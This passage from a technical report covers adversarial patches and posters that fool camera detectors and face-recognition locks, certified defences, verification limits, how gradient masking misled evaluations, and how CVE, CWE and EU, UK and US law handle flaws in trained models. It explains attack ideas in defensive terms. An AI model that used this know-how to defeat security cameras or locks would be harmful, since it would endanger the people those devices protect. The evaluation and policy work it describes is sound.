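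On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, *PatchCleanser* reports 83.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 62.1% guaranteed accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. This guarantee is much more useful for a camera than the one from random noise. But if a person fills a quarter of the picture and a poster covers a third of that person, the poster takes up about 8% of the picture, and the guarantee no longer applies.

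The method is also slow. With 36 masks, the model runs 36 times for every picture, which takes about 112 milliseconds at 3.1 milliseconds per run, and it runs more times if the copies disagree. *CertMask* (2025) proposes a set of masks that requires less computation but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends guarantees from pictures with one label to pictures with several. Detectors are harder to protect because they also have to find each object.

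A device can also be designed only to detect the attack. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses certified detection, which guarantees a warning whenever a patch within the limit would change the model's answer on a protected picture. The device may still be unable to identify what is in front of it, but it can stop relying on the model, which can be enough for a lock to stay closed or a camera to alert a guard.

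### Exact verification and the networks it can handle

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a network will obey a stated rule under every permitted change to an input. If the proof fails, the verifier looks for an input that breaks the rule. For the weighted sum described earlier, the proof takes one line, because the lowest score an attacker can reach is *s* − *ε*(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

In a deep network, the verifier calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each internal unit could take. Many units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's range includes both positive and negative numbers, the verifier can use a loose estimate or split the problem into two cases. Splitting on 40 units could create 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion, so good verifiers use the loose estimates to rule out most cases without examining them.

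*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on networks with up to 138 million weights. But some tasks for the largest network allow changes to only one pixel, so the number of weights alone is a poor measure of what a verifier can prove.

The CIFAR-10 results are more informative. Developers had trained these networks to make proofs easier, and the winning verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each picture.

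| Permitted change per value | Ordinary pictures right | Proved right under every permitted change | No result in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

When an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range, the proof covers about a third of the pictures, and the network gets more than 40% of unaltered pictures wrong. The top-ranked network on RobustBench does far better on both altered and unaltered pictures, but nobody has proved that a new attack won't lower its score.

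Verification of detectors is further behind. The competition included a version of YOLOv2 that its developers had simplified to make verification possible. Its input images are 52 × 52 pixels, while the Raspberry Pi detector's have about 38 times as many pixels. Another test checked whether indoor objects keep their labels when the camera moves, but it covered movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a single step.

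Verification works better for small networks with few inputs. One long-standing test uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and about 13,000 weights, and engineers can write down exactly what it should do. They can't define "recognise a person" that exactly, so a verifier can only prove that small changes to particular test pictures won't change the label, not that the network will recognise the next person the camera sees.

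Verifiers can be wrong too, because they may contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed program that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner. Rounding can also make a network's output on a device differ slightly from the output in the proof, so a manufacturer should verify the compressed model that it ships.

### Why many published defences failed

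A defence can stop an attack without making the model more reliable. Suppose a camera rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before running its model. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to alter the picture. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can search for them by leaving it out when calculating the gradient, then putting it back to check whether the altered picture works.

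Researchers call this gradient masking. A RobustBench table from late 2020 listed four published defences whose accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0% and 1.35%, little or no better than no defence.

AutoAttack can miss the problem too. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models with an extra network in front of them. A standard attack with 50 steps and five restarts lowered their accuracy by only a few percentage points. Attacks that do not use gradients could still break these models, so the researchers combined several of them and chose among them at random, which defeated those attacks. They estimated that the combinations would come close to record accuracy under AutoAttack, but attacks designed for the defence reduced the combinations' accuracy almost to zero.

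This calls for some caution about the 75.3% record. The step that Amini and colleagues added blocks the gradient wherever it removes a variation, and they tried an adaptive attack, designed around the defence, on a much smaller network. The original network's 73.7% does not depend on that step. Nobody has shown that the extra 1.6 points are not real, but a buyer should want to see an adaptive attack on the large model.

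A few simple tests can show when a model only seems to resist attacks. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a model that resists attacks should not lose much accuracy when the tester switches to a stronger attack that changes the image by the same amount. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed every time, since it could turn the whole picture grey. If it fails, the attack is not working properly. *Auto-ART* (2026) also compares white-box attacks, which use knowledge of the model's internals, with black-box attacks, which should not do better because they have less information. It tests several kinds of change as well, to find weaknesses that a single test would miss.

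When testing a camera, the tester should know the entire defence and attack the whole processing chain, including the resizing, the confidence threshold, the smoothing over several frames and the alert rule. They should print the attack patterns and film them at the distances where the camera will be used. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists separate measures for missed objects and false detections. A manufacturer needs both, because a defence that reduces one type of error can increase the other. The tester has to design a new attack whenever the manufacturer changes the defence.

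### Checks outside the model

A device can combine results from several frames or sensors, and the right way to combine them depends on which mistake is more dangerous. An alarm can go off when either a camera or a heat sensor detects someone, so an intruder has to fool both. But this causes more false alarms, because each sensor adds its own. A lock should open only when two checks both succeed, which makes it harder for an intruder to open but also more likely to reject its owner.

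The same choice applies to tracking over time. The road-sign tests showed that when a car remembers a single detection, it is hard to hide a real sign from it but easy to fool it with a fake one. So a camera might alert someone after one confident detection, while a lock should require agreement over several frames. The extra frames add little protection if the attacker holds up a pattern that works in all of them.

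When a system adds the scores from two sensors, an attacker can defeat it by fooling only one. Suppose the system reports a person when the camera and heat scores total at least 1.0, and without an attack they are 0.9 and 0.6. An attacker who lowers the camera score to 0.1 brings the total down to 0.7, so the system misses the person, even though the heat sensor alone would have raised an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Giving each sensor its own threshold, or limiting how much one sensor can lower the total, would prevent this.

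The lidar check by Nagata and colleagues and the exposure check by Domeke and colleagues both compare physical measurements, and both have produced measurable gains. Neither needs to recognise anything in the scene.

Combined sensors can fail together. The survey by Dela Cruz and colleagues describes a patch that attacked visible-light and thermal cameras at the same time. Sound can also disturb the motion sensors used to check lidar. If an attacker can fool one check in 5% of attempts and another in 2%, the chance of fooling both is 0.1% only if the two are independent. If every attack that fools the second also fools the first, the chance is 2%, and the first check adds no protection.

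Hand-written limits can reduce the harm from an attack without detecting it. A rule in a car's software can prevent hard braking in response to a speed limit sign alone, especially if the map shows a motorway. A home system can turn on a light when it recognises a face but require more evidence before opening a door. Shielding, filters and signatures on model files help protect the data these rules depend on.

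When two checks disagree, the software also needs a safe response. An alarm can send both pictures to a person. A lock can stay closed to someone outside but must still open from the inside in case of fire. The choice is harder for a moving car, because a sudden stop may itself cause a collision. Slowing down gradually is often safer.

### A door lock with one check and with two

Suppose a front door opens when a camera recognises the owner's face. The model turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with a stored list and produces a similarity score. Hand-written code opens the door if the score exceeds a threshold. An attacker might show the camera a photograph, or wear the patterned glasses frames that Guo and colleagues mention as an attack on face recognition.

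If, for illustration, the attacker succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of getting in within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A hand-written rule that makes the lock refuse further attempts after three failures reduces this to 14%, with no change to the model.

Now add a keypad with a randomly chosen six-digit code, and assume that face recognition rejects the owner 3% of the time and that the owner mistypes the code 1% of the time.

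| Rule for opening the door | Attacker without the code, three attempts | Attacker who knows the code, three attempts | Owner rejected at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| Face or code | 14% | 100% | 0.03% |
| Face and code | Less than 0.001% | 14% | 4% |

Offering the code as an alternative to face recognition makes the lock more convenient but gives an attacker a second way in. Requiring both makes the lock far safer against someone who doesn't know the code. Even an attacker who could fool the camera every time would have only a three-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. If someone has watched the owner type the code, the lock's security depends on face recognition again.

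A second camera would add much less security than the code, because a pattern worn on the face may fool both cameras but doesn't affect whether the typed code is correct. If each camera is fooled in 5% of attempts and their failures are independent, an attacker would fool both in 0.25% of attempts. But two cameras with similar models may accept the same pair of glasses, and then the chance stays close to 5%.

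The three-attempt limit lets anyone at the door lock the owner out by failing three times. A short delay that grows after each failure, together with an ordinary key, reduces this risk. The key must be at least as hard to copy as the other checks are to defeat, or an attacker will copy the key instead.

Both checks also depend on the code that reads their results. If a command injection flaw in the lock's web page lets an intruder run the "open" command, the intruder can get in without passing either check. The manufacturer should therefore leave the final decision to a small program, separate from the network software, that opens the door only after verifying both results itself.

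## Reporting, repairing and regulating flaws in trained models

A manufacturer that finds a command injection flaw in the web page of a face-recognition door lock can get a CVE number for it, correct a few lines of code and send owners an update. If researchers show that patterned glasses open the lock, nobody has settled whether that flaw should get a number or what would count as repairing it. Device laws were likewise written for flaws that a manufacturer can patch. The EU has separate rules on attacks against trained models, but they cover few cameras and do not yet apply.

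### The same six steps for code and for weights

Whether anyone repairs a flaw often depends on whether it has a CVE number. Security teams use scanners that identify which version of a program a machine is running and look up the CVE numbers for that version. If a scanner finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, for example, it reports CVE-2017-9788 and the team installs a newer version. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) adds that US government rules may order agencies to fix all "known" vulnerabilities. In practice, that means flaws in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only those with a CVE number.

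Researchers at the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC wanted to know what would happen if flaws in trained models got CVE numbers, as ordinary software flaws do. They applied the six steps that security teams use for ordinary flaws to the adversarial T-shirt of 2020, which hid its wearer from two public detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. They called the imaginary entry CVE-tee.

| Step | Error in a camera's firmware | T-shirt that hides people from a detector |
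|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers find the error in the code | Researchers calculate a pattern against a public model |
| Report | The manufacturer receives it | Many companies may use copies of the model, and none is clearly responsible |
| Analysis | An engineer finds the faulty lines | Nobody can say which weights to change |
| Coordination | The manufacturer lists the affected products | No list shows which products contain the model |
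| Disclosure | Details usually wait until a fix is ready | Researchers usually publish without warning anyone |
| Response | Owners install new firmware | Owners can change the camera or its surroundings, but have no patch to install |

Coordination looks like the hardest of these steps. The developers of Faster R-CNN released it first in MATLAB and later in Python, and others rebuilt it for several more software packages. YOLOv2 has been available since 2016. A camera maker could have started from any of these versions, and makers rarely tell customers which one they used.

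Spring and colleagues suggested responding with measures outside the model, such as making staff wear a uniform or switching to infrared cameras. They expected a pattern that fools infrared cameras to be much harder to make than a printed shirt. It is harder, but Zhu and colleagues have since used an insulated coat to hide people from a thermal detector in more than three-quarters of images, so the advice to switch to infrared is weaker than it was.

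Specialists disagree about how soon to disclose flaws that have no patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) summarises a July 2022 workshop of researchers, lawyers, companies and officials. One participant argued that these flaws should stay secret for longer, because publishing them helps attackers. Another argued that secrecy is meant to give a manufacturer time to write a patch, so if no patch is coming, users should hear about the flaw and protect themselves. The second argument seems stronger for home cameras, because published papers already explain how to calculate patterns that fool them, and an owner who knows about the patterns can add a motion sensor.

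### A severity score of 0 or 10

Security teams use severity scores to decide what to fix first. Version 3.1 of the usual scoring system has eight questions about a flaw, including how an attacker reaches it, how difficult the attack is and what harm it does. Spring and colleagues answered them for the general weakness of trained classifiers. An attacker might reach some classifier over the internet, without a password or help from the user, and the worst reasonable result might be a car crash. These answers gave a score of 10.0, the maximum.

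They doubted this result was sensible. Scores are based on the reasonable worst case, but a recognition model can sort holiday photographs or steer a car, so its worst case depends on the product around it. If every trained model scored above 9, the scores would no longer help people choose between models.

A poster that hides a person from a home camera shows another problem. If the attack does not spread to other parts of the system, the score is

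6.42·*I* + 8.22·*V*·*C*·*P*·*U*

rounded up to one decimal place. *I* measures the harm and is 0.56 if the detector's answer becomes worthless but nothing leaks and nothing stops working. *C* is 0.44 for a difficult attack, and *P* and *U* are both 0.85 because the attacker needs neither a password nor the owner's help. *V* describes how the attacker reaches the device. It is 0.20 for physical contact and 0.85 for a network connection, which gives scores of 4.2 and 5.9. Neither answer is right, because a person holding a poster neither touches the camera nor connects to it, and the two remaining options also assume some kind of access to the device or its network.

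### The notice of March 2020

CERT/CC published its notice on trained classifiers on 19 March 2020 under its own number, VU#425163, without a CVE number. In the notice, CERT/CC warns that an attacker who can influence the input to a neural network classifier can make it give a wrong answer if it was trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that nearly all developers use. The attack takes from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary machines. The examples include attacks on speech recognition, glasses frames that fooled face recognition, and stickers on a closed test road that made a Tesla change lanes.

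A vulnerability notice usually lists the affected vendors and the version that fixes the problem. CERT/CC's notice for this flaw lists no vendors because it doesn't describe a particular product, and CERT/CC wrote that it knew of no specific practical solution. It left the severity questions blank, so the page displays a score of 0, although three of the notice's four authors later scored the flaw at 10.0. CERT/CC recommended adversarial training and layers of protection around the model, and warned that cleaning up the input or hiding the gradient does not work against an attacker who knows about the defense.

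The notice's formal definition is too strong if read literally. It describes an altered input that gets an arbitrary label while differing from the original by less than "some arbitrary" amount. But a network's scores change gradually as its input changes, so if the correct label scores clearly higher than the others, a small enough change to the input cannot alter the result. Verification software has proved this for many individual images. The practical warning still holds, because changes too small for a person to notice can be enough to change the label.

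Spring and colleagues also concluded that the notice qualified for a CVE number under the rules of the time. Those rules allowed a single number for a flaw in a method if nobody knew a secure way to use the method, as had happened with MD5, a broken cryptographic algorithm. Several analysts at CERT/CC disagreed because gradient descent has no owner who could fix it, not every model receives input from attackers, and many organisations must promptly repair anything with a CVE number. They preferred to call the flaw a kind of weakness, which belongs in the CWE catalogue.

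### How many entries concern a model

As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the National Vulnerability Database that described a flaw in a trained model. That entry, CVE-2019-20634, concerns Proofpoint's email protection. An attacker could use the outputs of its spam-filtering model to build a copy, then use the copy to write messages that got past the filter.

The true number was probably slightly higher. Spring and colleagues had already pointed to CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple said it fixed by improving the machine learning models. A search for entries about models can easily miss one like this, because the entry names a phone feature.

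Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025.

| Group | Share of entries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in software used to build or run AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks on AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| Everything else | 98.43% | 126,000 |

The second group, which grew from 2024 onwards, does not represent 670 flawed models, because the classification of attacks that Maugeri used includes prompt injection, which is often catalogued as a flaw in the application around the model. If the agents also wrongly put just 0.5% of the unrelated entries into this group, they would add about 630 false ones, nearly as many as the group contains. The study's abstract reports no error rate. It is safer to conclude that ordinary flaws in AI software outnumber attacks on AI in the catalogue, though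 even this depends on the agents' accuracy.

HiddenLayer's work on Wyze cameras fits the pattern. The injection through the Wi-Fi name got a CVE entry, and the posters did not.

### Whether a model can have a CVE

The people who run the catalogue have found this difficult too. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) recorded that its AI working group had surveyed members about particular cases and received "surprisingly mixed results". The next month, the Program published guidance titled *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*. It still applies the same rules to all products, and organisations that issue CVE IDs may not base their decision solely on a product's use of AI.

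That left plenty of room for disagreement about individual flaws. By October 2025 the working group had drafted a further playbook for companies that release AI products, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The draft focused on prompt injection and errors in code that loads models. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

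NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases models, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that a set of weights is a file of numbers that does what its training made it do. If a malicious model file runs code when a program opens it, NVIDIA places the fault in the file format or the program. If strangers can copy a model by querying it without limit, it places the fault in the service that lets them. It compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query because a web application passed the query on unchecked.

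NVIDIA also questions whether an entry would help anyone. All models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so an entry for one model would only repeat what is true of all of them. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because those particular weights can be identified and replaced.

The database comparison works well for an internet service, which can require a login and limit queries, but badly for a camera. A web programmer can separate a query from the data in it. The program around a detector cannot control who walks past, and it has no reliable way to recognise a picture in which the detector has missed someone, so attributing the fault to the application does not give its programmers a way to fix it.

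All models share the general weakness, but a particular pattern often works on only some of them. The thermal coat worked far better against one detector than against another, and the patterns that hid a stop sign from one production car failed on a second. A company choosing between models would find it useful to know which versions of each model a pattern defeats.

*Building Trust* (2024) proposes that model providers should handle security flaws much as software companies do. They would accept confidential reports, assess them and assign CVE numbers to the ones they recognise as security problems. If a provider refused to assign a number, the researcher who reported the flaw could apply to the CVE Program. Providers would also publish machine-readable statements of which known flaws affect each model and which do not.

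*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes separate AI-CVE numbers, issued by specially authorised organisations. Its example, rated 9.0 for severity, is an attack that reveals whether a person's record was in the training data. Most participants in Musser's workshop saw no need for a separate system. A device maker would probably agree, because it would otherwise have to check two catalogues for every product.

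Spring and colleagues did not expect numbering model flaws to overwhelm the catalogue. They estimated that models would add at most several hundred entries a year, which would be around 1% of the 48,171 entries that Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports for 2025. They worried more that researchers might stop sharing models if an entry looked like a mark against their work.

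### What the current CVE rules imply

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability broadly enough to include flaws in a trained model. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. More detailed rules narrow this definition, but none mentions cameras, so the last column below is an interpretation.

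| Flaw | Relevant rule | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing length check in code that loads a model | General definition | An entry |
| Detector with a deliberately planted backdoor | Products altered to become malicious may count | Depends on the organisation's judgement |
| Mask that opens a face-recognition lock | Physical attacks count if the product claims to resist them | Possibly an entry |
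| Poster that hides a person from a camera | Getting past "inherently imperfect detection" normally does not count | Probably no entry |

The rule on imperfect detection has exceptions, such as when the technique is fundamentally ineffective. A researcher could argue that a detector meets this exception if one cheap poster always defeats it, but the manufacturer could reply that the detector works well on every ordinary visitor. HiddenLayer's posters would have been weak evidence for the researcher because they didn't work reliably.

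A manufacturer can settle whether a problem is a vulnerability by calling it one, because under the rules others should then accept its judgement. In Apple's Face ID entry, for example, Apple could name the affected product and ship better weights because it controls the model, the phone and the updates. The rules are much less helpful when a researcher and a manufacturer disagree. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) records an attendee's point that the Program has no way to block an assignment.

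An entry for a flaw is useful when it identifies the version of a model that a product maker should replace and another version that performs measurably better, whether the flaw came from an attacker or from ordinary training. NVIDIA is right that an entry for "detectors can be fooled" would help nobody.

### Four weaknesses specific to AI

CWE, the catalogue of kinds of weakness, avoids the argument about individual products. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published on 30 April 2026, brings together 17 weaknesses that are common in products using AI. Only four are specific to AI, as MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists them:

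- poor handling of altered inputs in automatic recognition, the weakness behind adversarial patches;
- failure to check what a generative model produces;
- prompts that let a language model confuse outside text with the developer's instructions;
- generative models with settings that cause too many errors.

The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses. Two are forms of command injection, which also affected the Hikvision and Wyze cameras. Another is missing authorisation, as in the Meari broker, which never checked who owned a camera. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses like these.

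The list has gaps for anyone securing a smart camera. Of the four AI entries, only the one on altered inputs clearly applies to an ordinary person detector. None of the 17 entries covers poisoned training data, buffer overflows or hard-coded passwords, although the wider catalogue includes the last two. In 2020, Spring and colleagues compared the catalogue's only AI entry at the time with Microsoft and Harvard researchers' list of 11 ways to attack learning systems. They estimated that at least ten more entries were needed, and three have been added in the six years since.

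MITRE says progress has been slow because researchers have mostly described attacks, while the catalogue is meant to list the underlying weaknesses. Its AI working group still finds the two hard to separate. The weakness behind a buffer overflow is a missing check, but the explanations for a detector fooled by a T-shirt range from fragile patterns in the data to overlapping features, and each would suggest a different entry.

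### Repair by retraining

To repair a model, developers usually add examples of the attack to the training data and train again. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can be expensive or impossible, can make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and rarely comes with a guarantee that it hasn't introduced new flaws. They also cite research in which meeting a formal definition of a successful patch did not guarantee that the flaw was gone.

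An engineer who fixes code can often show that a particular input will never work again, for example because a length check now rejects every overlong value. Retraining only makes a wrong answer less likely. Suppose a manufacturer films a person with an adversarial poster 300 times, and the retrained detector finds the person every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the detector would still pass 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of such tests by luck. The manufacturer can be fairly confident that the poster works less than 1% of the time under the conditions it filmed. The test doesn't show how the detector would handle the poster at night, or a new poster calculated against the new weights.

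Retraining can also break cases that used to work, because the model uses the same weights for everything it recognises. Suppose the old model labels 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures correctly and the new one 9,520. The new model may have corrected 220 mistakes and made 200 new ones. A customer whose front path resembles those 200 pictures would get worse results after the update. The manufacturer should therefore compare the models picture by picture as well as by their totals, recheck the confidence threshold, and repeat the tests on the compressed version that runs on the device.

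It is unclear whether the new poster should count as a separate flaw in the CVE catalogue. Under the CVE rules, organisations should count flaws separately if someone can fix them separately. Counting every new pattern as a new flaw could add entries for one detector indefinitely, while counting all the patterns as one flaw would create an entry that nobody can ever close.

Attacks are also hard to confirm because, as *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes, models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A detector that misses a burglar in a patterned coat has the same weights a second later, when it correctly reports the postman.

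### Products built on the same model

Releasing a better version of a public model does not repair products already built on the old one. Each company has changed the weights by training on its own pictures, so it normally has to repeat that training on the new version and retest the result. It may be unable to do this if it no longer has the pictures. Musser and colleagues add that devices may run slightly different versions adapted to local data, and that an attack or defence that works on one version may not work on another.

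Someone first has to know which products a flaw affects. According to the CVE Program, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described at its July 2026 forum how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a shared software component with the products that contain it. Tracing flaws is even harder with models. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), the two standard formats for software inventories can attach a CVE number to a file or package, but not to the models trained or run with it. Model cards, the usual information sheets for published models, carry no CVE information.

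If the altered Ultralytics packages of December 2024 had planted a trigger instead of mining cryptocurrency, a camera maker would have needed to know whether any of its detectors came from a computer with one of the four altered versions installed. *TAIBOM* proposes a record that links each finished system to its training code, the code that runs it, its weights and its settings, each signed and versioned separately. The maker could use such a record to trace the affected detectors, but would still have to repair them.

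### Device law in the UK and the EU

The UK's rules for connected consumer products have applied since 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. They ban universal default passwords such as "admin". A manufacturer must also publish a way to report security problems and state the minimum period for which it will supply security updates. The law does not set a minimum length for that period. It also requires no test of what a camera recognises, so a camera can comply even if a printed picture reliably defeats its detector.

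The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. This duty also covers products already on the market.

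Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. For at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter, they must repair flaws without delay and supply security updates, normally free of charge. They must also keep a list of the main software components. The Act requires a stricter assessment of security cameras, baby monitors and smart locks before sale. It does not cover cars because they have their own approval rules.

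The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This seems broad enough to cover a detector that a poster can fool, but the Act's duties are harder to apply to such a detector. A manufacturer has to report exploitation only when it has reliable evidence of it, and a burglar the camera fails to detect may leave none. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would stop the sale of almost every camera with a trained detector if authorities applied it to adversarial examples in general. A milder reading is more likely, because the Act ties the ban to the manufacturer's own risk assessment, but the ban does not yet apply and no authority has had to decide. It is also unclear whether the component list must name the public model a detector came from.

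### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, also from 2024, directly addresses attacks on models. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained models, adversarial examples and attempts to extract confidential information. The article does not specify a test or a minimum accuracy under attack.

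These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as remote biometric identification. For AI in products that certain other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

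Few home cameras are likely to qualify as high-risk.

| Device | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Cameras that identify people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Cameras that infer emotions, where the Act allows them | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Door lock that only confirms its owner's face | Generally no, because the Act exempts systems that only verify identity |
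| Home camera that detects people, pets and packages | Generally no |
| Car that recognises road signs | Not directly; the EU must take the requirements into account in future vehicle rules |

A doorbell that announces familiar visitors by name is harder to place, because it compares faces with a stored collection but serves one household.

The two EU laws overlap for high-risk products. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its documents show it reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. Only the Cyber Resilience Act applies to an ordinary home camera. The camera's maker must fix a command injection flaw, but no rule limits how often the detector may miss a person who is trying to fool it.

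### Liability in the United States

The United States had no comprehensive AI or cybersecurity law when Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023. The main federal law against hacking often depends on unauthorised access to a computer, which someone who fools a camera by wearing a patterned coat has not gained. Another part of the law prohibits damaging a computer's integrity, but only if the attacker transmits a program, information, code or command. The workshop advised against creating a new offence, because a broad one could criminalise harmless behaviour and other laws, such as those against burglary, probably cover malicious attacks already.

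Manufacturers could face legal action over flawed models. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against many companies that failed to protect customers' data. Musser and colleagues knew of no case about a model that was easy to fool, but they thought the Commission could accuse a company of deception for advertising a model as robust despite foreseeable flaws. Under that approach, a camera maker's legal risk would depend partly on the claims it makes on its packaging.
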